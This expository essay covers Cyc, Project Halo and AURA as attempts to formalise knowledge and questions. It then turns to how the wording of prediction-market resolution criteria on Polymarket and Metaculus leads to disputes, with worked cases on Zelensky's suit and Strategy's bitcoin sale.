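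Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how staff at Lenat's company, Cycorp, found knowledge to enter into Cyc. They looked for places where a text relies on the reader's common sense. If a text says a horse was led into a barn while "its head was still wet", readers know the head is the horse's, but if "its roof" was wet, they know the roof is the barn's. The staff noted that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then made each rule as general as they could, such as "animals have heads". A general rule can save a lot of work. The 10,000 most common kinds of living things form about 50 million pairs, and a single rule about the biological family tree lets Cyc infer that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for nearly all the other pairs.

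Lenat's *CYC* reported in 1995 that a hundred person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million handmade axioms. By 2023, the project had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of assertions. Liu's *Cyc* also gives 2,000 person-years, and reports 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million, which works out to about $7 and eight minutes of working time per rule. According to Lenat and Marcus, software tools helped the staff generalize, but people wrote the rules by hand and checked each one.

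Cycorp's customers used Cyc for specialized work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart), and the system was supposed to return suitable patients and explain its choices. In another project with the clinic, Cyc received statistical links between mutations and diseases and looked for chains of causes that could explain them. Lenat and Marcus say explaining a given link was far faster than proposing causal chains without one, but they don't report how often the explanations were right.

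### A language for stating almost anything

Cyc started with a simple format similar to today's knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between pairs of things. By the late 1980s Lenat's team had replaced it with CycL, a logical language meant to express anything that people say or write. In the style of CycL, with invented names for the predicates, "The inspector believes that an open clinic received a contaminated batch" becomes:

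```
(believes Inspector
  (thereExists ?clinic
    (thereExists ?batch
      (and (isa ?clinic OpenClinic)
           (received ?clinic ?batch)
           (isa ?batch ContaminatedBatch)))))
```

Each bracketed expression begins with an operator or a predicate, a question mark introduces a variable, and `isa` means that something belongs to a class. Everything after the first line is the statement behind the official's original question. First-order logic could express that part too, but it has no predicate like `believes`, which applies to a whole sentence instead of an object.

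Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a particular date. The result looked right at first glance, but it represented the date as touching the object, misused several predicates, and left out "you" entirely. A current model would probably do better.

Cyc divides its assertions into about 10,000 contexts called microtheories. Assertions in the same microtheory share assumptions and should be consistent, but they may contradict assertions in other microtheories. For instance, a query for Jedi returns several in the *Star Wars* context and none in the real world. When a new assertion contradicts an old one, a software tool alerts the staff, who may find that both are right, but for different years or places.

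Microtheories keep assertions short, because assertions in the context for 2023 don't have to mention the year. But queries then need a context too. If clinic A was open in March and closed in April, the official's question has no definite answer until someone chooses a month. A parser could produce the correct formula and still run it in the wrong context.

Most of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and uses further rules to choose between them. Suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, that most people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc gives priority to the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. This reasoning doesn't produce a probability like the 0.262 for the official's question. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred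 steps. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all hundred were right would be only 37%.

### Why Cyc has over 1,100 reasoning programs

A general theorem prover for a language as expressive as CycL is extremely slow. Lenat's team therefore wrote Cyc's knowledge in CycL and left most of the reasoning to special-purpose programs, which can store the same facts in other forms. Cyc had 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

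One program handles relations that carry over from link to link, such as "is located in". It works out all the indirect links in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step, but this takes extra storage. For a chain of 100 clinics, each passing stock to the next, the program would store 4,950 pairs instead of 99. Other programs solve quadratic equations or balance chemical reactions.

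Cyc works on a question in steps, each time using the most efficient of its programs that can make progress, until it finds an answer or runs out of time. If Cyc is too slow in a new field, the staff show its reasoning to experts and ask how they avoid so many steps. Their answers often lead to another special-purpose program.

Cyc kept its general theorem prover as a last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat writes that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. The team therefore switched it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

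These were queries that the other programs had failed to answer, so the footnote doesn't show how a general prover would do on easier ones. It does show that Cyc can't answer every question that CycL can express. If none of the special-purpose programs can solve a question, even a perfect translation into CycL won't produce an answer.

### What Lenat and his critics concluded

Lenat came to regard the search for a single representation of knowledge as a trap, because only a very expressive logic could represent everything and his team had failed to find a fast, general way to reason in it. He and Marcus still rejected simpler languages, because people constantly talk about beliefs, hopes and possibilities. They wanted to combine Cyc with language models, which would draft translations and propose new rules, while Cyc checked claims and supplied explanations. They also conceded that Cyc's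 knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and that its reasoning was often too slow.

Liu judges Cyc by its original promise and finds no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years, a problem made worse by Cycorp's secrecy. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) shares Lenat and Marcus's distrust of language models, but also calls Cyc's reception outside Cycorp lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. These criticisms are compatible with Lenat's account, since Cyc could have given good answers in fields where it had suitable programs without ever learning to read and experiment by itself.

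### A chemistry exam for three knowledge bases

Project Halo tested formal questions more objectively, because outsiders wrote the questions and graded the answers. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, began its six-month pilot in 2002. Three teams, from Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and the research institute SRI International, had four months to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. SRI worked with the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing.

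The teams then received 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and had two weeks to translate them into logic by hand. A committee checked that the translations didn't leave out details or add any that would let a reader infer more than the English did. Three chemistry professors graded the answers and explanations. Because specialists wrote and checked the translations, the exam mostly tested the knowledge bases and the reasoning done with them.

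| | SRI's team | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of knowledge base | Similar to Ontoprise's | Similar to SRI's | About 100 times larger |
| Multiple-choice score | About 70% | About 70% | Just over 50% |
| Time for the whole exam | 5 hours | 2 hours | Over 12 hours |
| Time after later improvements | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | About 27 hours |

*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports that the systems answered between 30% and 50% of the questions correctly. UT Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* reports that the SRI team's system did well enough for an AP score of 3 out of 5, which earns credit at some leading universities. Cycorp's much larger knowledge base brought no measurable advantage. Its multiple-choice score was low partly because its system sometimes gave several letters as the answer and got no credit,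 a problem unrelated to chemistry. The system did slightly better than the others on questions that required detailed answers, but some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages.

All three languages could express most of the chemistry. Many errors came from the encoded knowledge, which was wrong, left out an assumption or was at the wrong level of detail. SRI's team seems to have benefited from employing four chemists. Some questions also required reasoning that the systems lacked. For example, the systems had the facts needed to explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 in front of HNO₃, but no method for comparing those facts.

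Another question asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual formula gives a hydrogen ion concentration of

√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸,

or a pH of 7.4. That can't be right, because an acid in water has a pH below 7. The formula ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself, and including them gives a pH of about 6.97. All three systems did badly on this question. A system that only computes a formula has no reason to reject the 7.4, however exact the arithmetic.

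The pilot cost each team about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. Judging by the page counts in the project's next phase, the full AP chemistry syllabus would fill about 600 pages, which would cost $6 million at that price.

### Students who had to reword the questions

In the next phase, SRI and its partners built AURA, a system that let scientists enter knowledge after 20 hours of training. Nineteen students and recent graduates, all new to AURA, asked the questions after four hours of training. They wrote in a restricted form of English that the system could translate into logic. If a sentence broke the rules, AURA gave advice on rephrasing it. Otherwise, it displayed its interpretation as a diagram for the student to check.

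Users had to state things that an exam takes for granted, as Peter Clark, Chaw and colleagues (2007), in *Capturing and Answering Questions Posed to a Knowledge-Based System*, show. One question is about an object thrown horizontally from a cliff 125 metres high, and asks how long it takes to reach the ground. The restricted version adds that the initial vertical velocity is zero. With that information, the answer is

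√(2 × 125 / 9.8) ≈ 5 seconds.

An object that starts out moving upward at 10 metres per second would take about 6 seconds, which was also one of the exam's possible answers.

AURA could supply some assumptions itself. Another question asks what force will stop a cyclist within 10 metres but does not state that she slows down at a constant rate. The system searched its knowledge base for a model that could produce an answer and found one that assumes a constant rate. But it rejected words such as "probably" and "mostly", because its logic could not represent them. It could also drop a word silently. In a question about a cell with a "large central vacuole", the logical form left out "central" because the knowledge base had no information about it.

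The students did about as well as experienced users in biology and chemistry, but worse in physics, where questions needed longer descriptions. These results come from 50 questions per subject that the researchers chose to suit AURA's abilities. When experienced people entered the knowledge and asked all the new questions, AURA scored 47% in biology, about 40% in physics and 18% in chemistry.

Gunning and colleagues call the students' scores an upper bound, because the students knew the right answers and could recognize when AURA had found them. Finding a wording that worked often took several attempts. Some users also simplified a question so much that AURA could answer it correctly without most of the reasoning the question was meant to test. The official, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't search for a successful wording this way.

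*Interpreting Loosely Encoded Questions*, which analysed questions from Project Halo, calls mismatches between queries and knowledge bases "common and unavoidable". Every knowledge base reflects its designers' arbitrary choices, but the mismatches fall into a few types. For example, an official might ask whether clinic A is contaminated when the database records contamination only for batches.

A system may parse a question correctly and still be unable to answer it. *Question Generation from a Knowledge Base* (Chaudhri, Clark and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that responds to this problem by suggesting questions. This could save users a lot of frustration, but it could also lead them to settle for a question they had not meant to ask.

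### Ontologies that say less

While Cyc needed trained specialists, Wikidata lets anyone add facts. Most of its statements link an item to a value, such as Paris to France through the property "country", and may include dates and sources. Contributors don't need to learn a logic or agree on a theory of what countries are. Wikidata has over 100 million items, and Wikipedia and many other services use it.

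This simplicity leaves more work for the person asking the question. A Wikidata statement has no variables, so it can't express the rule that every clinic that received a contaminated batch is exposed. Anyone looking for exposed clinics has to put the rule into the query by joining deliveries to contaminated batches. Two officials who use different rules may get different lists, whereas an ontology with a shared definition would give them the same one.

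Project Halo also supported a lighter tool, Semantic MediaWiki+, which lets a community build an ontology on wiki pages. Gunning and colleagues describe it as widely used, including for project management and large collections of terms. AURA was much more powerful, but in 2010 its developers were still preparing it to handle a whole textbook.

Wikidata's success doesn't prove that simple languages are better, because Wikidata is also free and open, while most of Cyc was proprietary. Openness may explain as much of the difference in adoption as simplicity does. Wide use is also weak evidence of accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

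### Which problems a learned world model would avoid

Much of the difficulty in these projects came from entering knowledge by hand. In one of AURA's biology tests, a newly trained biologist's knowledge base answered 21% of the selected questions after 120 hours of work and 60% after 300. An experienced biologist reached 60% in 120 hours. Cycorp found that larger teams usually got less done in total, though three biologists in India worked well together on AURA. A world model that learns from data avoids this labour, but it may still learn things that are false.

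If people put formal queries to a learned model, someone would still have to choose the context, state the hidden assumptions and match the words to the model's concepts, and the system would still need a practical way to compute the answer. Language models can now do most of the rewording that AURA left to students. They would probably add the assumption that the object on the cliff had no vertical velocity, but the user would have to notice any wrong assumptions. The Predictor in the Scientist AI design would accept plain English, including words such as "probably", but people would still have to decide what to include in the context.

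Cyc's reasoning is also easier to inspect than a learned model's. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of each rule, so a critic can point to the rule that is wrong, whereas a neural network has no such list of rules.

We can't tell from Cyc's history alone which of its choices held it back. It was one project, run by one company and led by one person for most of its life, and nobody built a second Cyc with a simpler language or an open knowledge base for comparison. Project Halo provides better evidence, because three teams encoded the same pages and took the same exam. Cycorp gained no measurable advantage from a knowledge base a hundred times larger, even on questions that needed some common sense, and this counts against Cyc. But a chemistry textbook explains most of what its readers need to know, and the teams had only four months. Common-sense knowledge might matter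 much more for a question about why patients stopped coming to a clinic.

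## What forecasting questions show about written resolution criteria

The students who tested AURA had to fit their questions to its vocabulary, whereas forecasting platforms keep questions in ordinary English and specify in advance what will count as a yes. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens, and a contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities without staking money and build a track record. Because money or reputation depends on the wording, participants have a strong reason to look for flaws in it.

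### The clinic question as a forecasting question

A forecasting question has a short headline, but its outcome depends on the resolution criteria underneath. On Polymarket the rules count and the title does not, as Nechepurenko notes in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026). The criteria usually name a source of evidence and a deadline. A fallback rule covers the case where the evidence never appears, and an arbiter decides whatever the rules leave unclear. The official's question could take this form:

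| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Headline | Did any open clinic receive a contaminated batch in March? |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if at least one clinic that treated a patient in March took delivery that month of a batch with a bacterial count above the legal limit |
| Named sources | The warehouse's delivery log and the national laboratory's published results |
| Deadline | 31 March for deliveries, 30 June for laboratory results |
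| Fallback rule | If no delivered batch has failed by 30 June but some are still untested, annul the question |
| Arbiter | An inspector from another region |

This version needs no schema. "At least one" rules out the "every clinic" reading, and the criteria define an open clinic and a contaminated batch. The fallback rule replaces the closed-world and open-world assumptions. Annulling the question treats an untested batch as unknown, while answering no by default would treat it as clean. The official could also add a condition about patients who received a dose, even though the original tables can't express it.

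The criteria still don't settle whether a clinic "took delivery" of a batch that it signed for and sent back unopened. They also provide no way to compute an answer. The formal query returns 0.262 from the records, but for the forecasting question somebody has to make a forecast and wait until June to learn the answer.

The deadline can greatly change the answer to a forecasting question. One week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket traders gave a strike by that date a probability of 0.20 and a strike by the end of the year 0.75 (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *Whether Is Not When*). Quoting either figure as "the chance of a strike", without its deadline, would have misled readers.

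### How often the wording causes trouble

To settle a Polymarket question, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, usually between two hours and two days, it stands. The first challenge normally restarts the process, and a second sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA tokens. UMA is a cryptocurrency project that settles such disputes.

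Nechepurenko reconstructed this process for 185,550 questions up to the end of November 2025. Traders disputed 1,604 of 159,447 proposed outcomes (1.0%), and 253 of these disputes concerned questions that had already gone back for a new proposal. The creators added clarifications to 1,350 questions (0.7%), mostly between the question's opening and the first proposed outcome. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a dispute rate of about 1.5% for UMA. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions.

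These rates don't show that Polymarket words its questions better than Metaculus, because a dispute requires someone to risk a bond, and Polymarket can end a question it can't resolve by paying both sides half. The average also mixes very different questions. In Nechepurenko's data, the dispute rate was 2.6% on one version of the platform's software and 0.3% on a later one, which could be because the rules were clearer or because more questions had obvious answers.

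### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

In May 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes throughout the war, even on formal occasions. The rules left the decision to a "consensus of credible reporting".

On 24 June Zelenskyy arrived at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* lists the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times* among the outlets that described the outfit as a suit or "suit-style". Other people objected that it had no tie and was not a matching set (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). One participant quoted by DL News argued that an earlier market had resolved to No and that nothing had changed.

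The question went to a vote three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the share of voting power behind each answer:

| Dispute | Yes | No suit yet | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 7.26% | 92.74% | – |
| 30 June | 6.00% | 93.76% | 0.24% |
| 4 July | 5.44% | 1.30% | 93.25% |

In June, voters who thought the outfit was not a suit had to choose "no suit yet", because Zelensky could still have worn one before the deadline. The first vote had therefore in effect decided the case, and the last vote only changed "not yet" to "no". The market closed on 8 July with a trading volume of $242 million.

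Everyone had seen the photographs, so more facts would not have helped. The question's logical form is simple, and a formal query with a predicate Suit(x) would have raised the same dispute. The rules relied on a consensus of the press but didn't specify how many outlets make a consensus or whether "suit-style" counts. A definition such as "a jacket and trousers of the same cloth" would have been easier to apply, but some traders would have lost money on an outfit that most people call a suit. A year later, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was held up by a dispute over the word "permanent", as Dina reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026).

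### A sale that came to light a day late

Another Polymarket question asked whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy) would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins, a tiny part of its holdings, between 26 and 31 May, and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. Before the filing became known, someone had proposed resolving the question as No. Traders disputed that proposal and then a second proposal of No, which sent the question to a vote.

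Polymarket added a note to the market saying that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify" (quoted in Protos's *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*). Frances reports in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* that the note appeared only after the conflict had begun. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, voters could choose No if they thought the announcement had to come before the deadline, Yes if they thought only the sale did, or "too early" if they found the rules too vague. The market settled as No. Two traders have since sued, claiming that Polymarket replaced the question of whether Strategy sold with the question of whether anyone had confirmed the sale in time (ReadWrite, *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*).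 No court has ruled on the claim.

Unlike "suit", the words "sells any Bitcoin" were clear enough. The two sides disagreed about what the deadline applied to, and logic can state both positions:

∃s (Sale(s) ∧ date(s) ≤ 31 May)

∃s ∃r (Sale(s) ∧ date(s) ≤ 31 May ∧ Confirms(r, s) ∧ date(r) ≤ 31 May)

Strategy's sale makes the upper formula true and the lower one false. Anyone writing the question as a formula would have had to choose between them before trading began, so a formal query would have prevented this dispute.

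### Voters who bet on the outcome

UMA weights each person's vote by the number of tokens they hold, and token holders may vote on questions they have bet on. In *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, reprinted by Mint, *The Wall Street Journal* analyzed a year of votes and linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. It found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held over half of the votes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

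UMA also fines people who vote with the minority. The fine is meant to encourage correct votes, but a voter who believes Yes is right and expects No to win has a reason to vote No. A 93% majority is therefore much weaker evidence than 93 of 100 independent judges agreeing. One voter who regularly bet on disputed markets defended voting on markets he had bet on, telling the *Journal* that people with no stake spend "five minutes max" on research. He may be right about the effort, but a voter with a large bet also has a motive to ignore what they find.

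Kalshi settles disputes itself, so traders know who is responsible, but they have to trust the company, and there are no public votes for a newspaper to analyse. Metaculus does much of the work before a question opens. Its approval checklist covers whether the headline is stronger or weaker than the criteria, and annulling a bad question does little harm because nobody has staked money. Polymarket plans to let new markets draw their outcomes from several sources, including UMA, starting in November, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). A direct data feed could settle a question about the price of bitcoin, but not one about a suit.

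### Language models that write and settle questions

Careful criteria take time to write, and language models can now do much of that work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had agents with web access draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a model could settle it later, and 1,499 questions remained after filtering and the removal of duplicates. Several months later, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro settled each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties.

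An expert then settled a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found three that should have been annulled and four that the system had settled wrongly, two of them because it had failed to annul them. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were valid and that the system settled about 95% correctly. They say the 4% of invalid questions is better than Metaculus's 8%, but the uncertainty range for their figure is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the difference could be due to chance. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions were harsher, judging 8% flawed and another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

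The system's main weakness was that it annulled too few questions, only 5 of the 1,499, when the expert's rate implies about 45. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Language models make a similar mistake when they write SQL for questions the data can't answer. Still, the results are a large improvement on 2024, when Paleka and colleagues discarded 2,095 of 4,763 generated questions because a model with web access couldn't resolve them or disagreed with the source article.

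Disputed questions are harder. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 resolved Polymarket questions that traders had disputed. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the final outcome in 89.6% of cases, and GPT-4o's search version agreed in 71.4%. The researchers relied on the prompt alone to limit the models to information from before the decision, so a model may have found news of the outcome. Agreement also doesn't show that a model was right, since copying UMA's mistakes would raise its score.

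Models could barely predict disputes from the text of the rules. On a set with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed questions, the best of four models scored 57%, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, not from the wording. But the two causes are hard to separate. The word "suit" seemed clear until Zelensky wore a jacket that was nearly a suit, and better readers than these models might have predicted the problem.

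### Criteria that drift away from the headline

Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and suggests asking what the country's score will be in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That score will be easy to look up, but it could fall sharply in a country that is nowhere near collapse, so someone worried about collapse gets a precise answer to a different question. This is the same kind of gap as the intent gap in SQL, except that the question's author introduces it on purpose to make the question easier to settle.

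Sometimes the criteria conflict with the facts. One Polymarket question asked whether DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March, with a tracking website as the named source. According to Protos, the site showed more than $3 billion, but the total rested on false figures. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes a market on the 2024 world blitz chess championship, where the organizers declared two winners although the format allowed only one. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a Kalshi market on debt in which many traders lost money because the criteria didn't match the headline. It adds that Metaculus questions fairly often resolve against the obvious answer on a technicality.

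Looser criteria leave the hard decisions to the arbiter. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* contrasts writing the details in advance with stating principles and working out the details when needed. The parties to a 2016 bet about restaurants that "regularly" sell cultured meat took the second approach by accident and had to appoint an arbiter five years later, according to Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. This can work between two people who trust each other, but the traders in the Strategy market lacked that trust and saw a detail added late as a change to the rules.

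### From what happened to what someone reported

Criteria often make a question checkable by tying it to a report, as in "Yes if the ministry reports by 31 March that an open clinic received a contaminated batch". This has a different probability from the official's question. Let f be the probability that a clinic did receive one, r the probability that the ministry then reports it in time, and e the probability that it reports one by mistake when there was none. The probability of a report is

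f × r + (1 − f) × e.

With f = 0.262, r = 0.6 and e = 0.02, the result is about 0.17. This is the right forecast about the ministry, but an official who takes it as the risk to patients underestimates that risk by a third.

A later deadline for the evidence narrows the gap, so the clinic question in the table allows three months for laboratory results. A similar rule would have let the Strategy market resolve on the June filing. If r rises to 0.95, the probability of a report is 0.264, almost the same as f, though partly because mistaken reports offset missing ones. A later deadline doesn't help if the report never comes. In Bosse and colleagues' sample, one question had no answer because a government shutdown had stopped data collection.

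Nobody knows how often this gap changes an outcome. Nechepurenko could not determine when the outside evidence became public for any of the 185,550 questions. Fan and colleagues dated 208 geopolitical events by the first web report that met the market's rule, and these dates reproduced 98% of the platform's outcomes. But they included only events that a single report could settle, such as air strikes, which the press usually covers within hours. Press reports are a much less reliable guide to contamination that a clinic has reason to hide.

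In the Scientist AI design, the official's question should be written in factual syntax, while the version about the ministry describes a communication act. An official who copied a platform's criteria into the Predictor without rewriting the question would therefore get the probability of the ministry's report rather than an answer to their own question.

The distinction also affects how developers can use settled questions, which are useful for training and testing because they come with answers. Polymarket's records list the Strategy market as No, although Strategy sold the bitcoins in May. If the developers entered "Strategy sold no bitcoin by 31 May" in factual syntax, they would be training the Predictor on a falsehood. They can safely record that Polymarket resolved the market to No. Scoring has the same problem, because developers who treated No as the correct answer to whether Strategy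 sold would penalize a Predictor for giving the sale a high probability, even though the sale happened.
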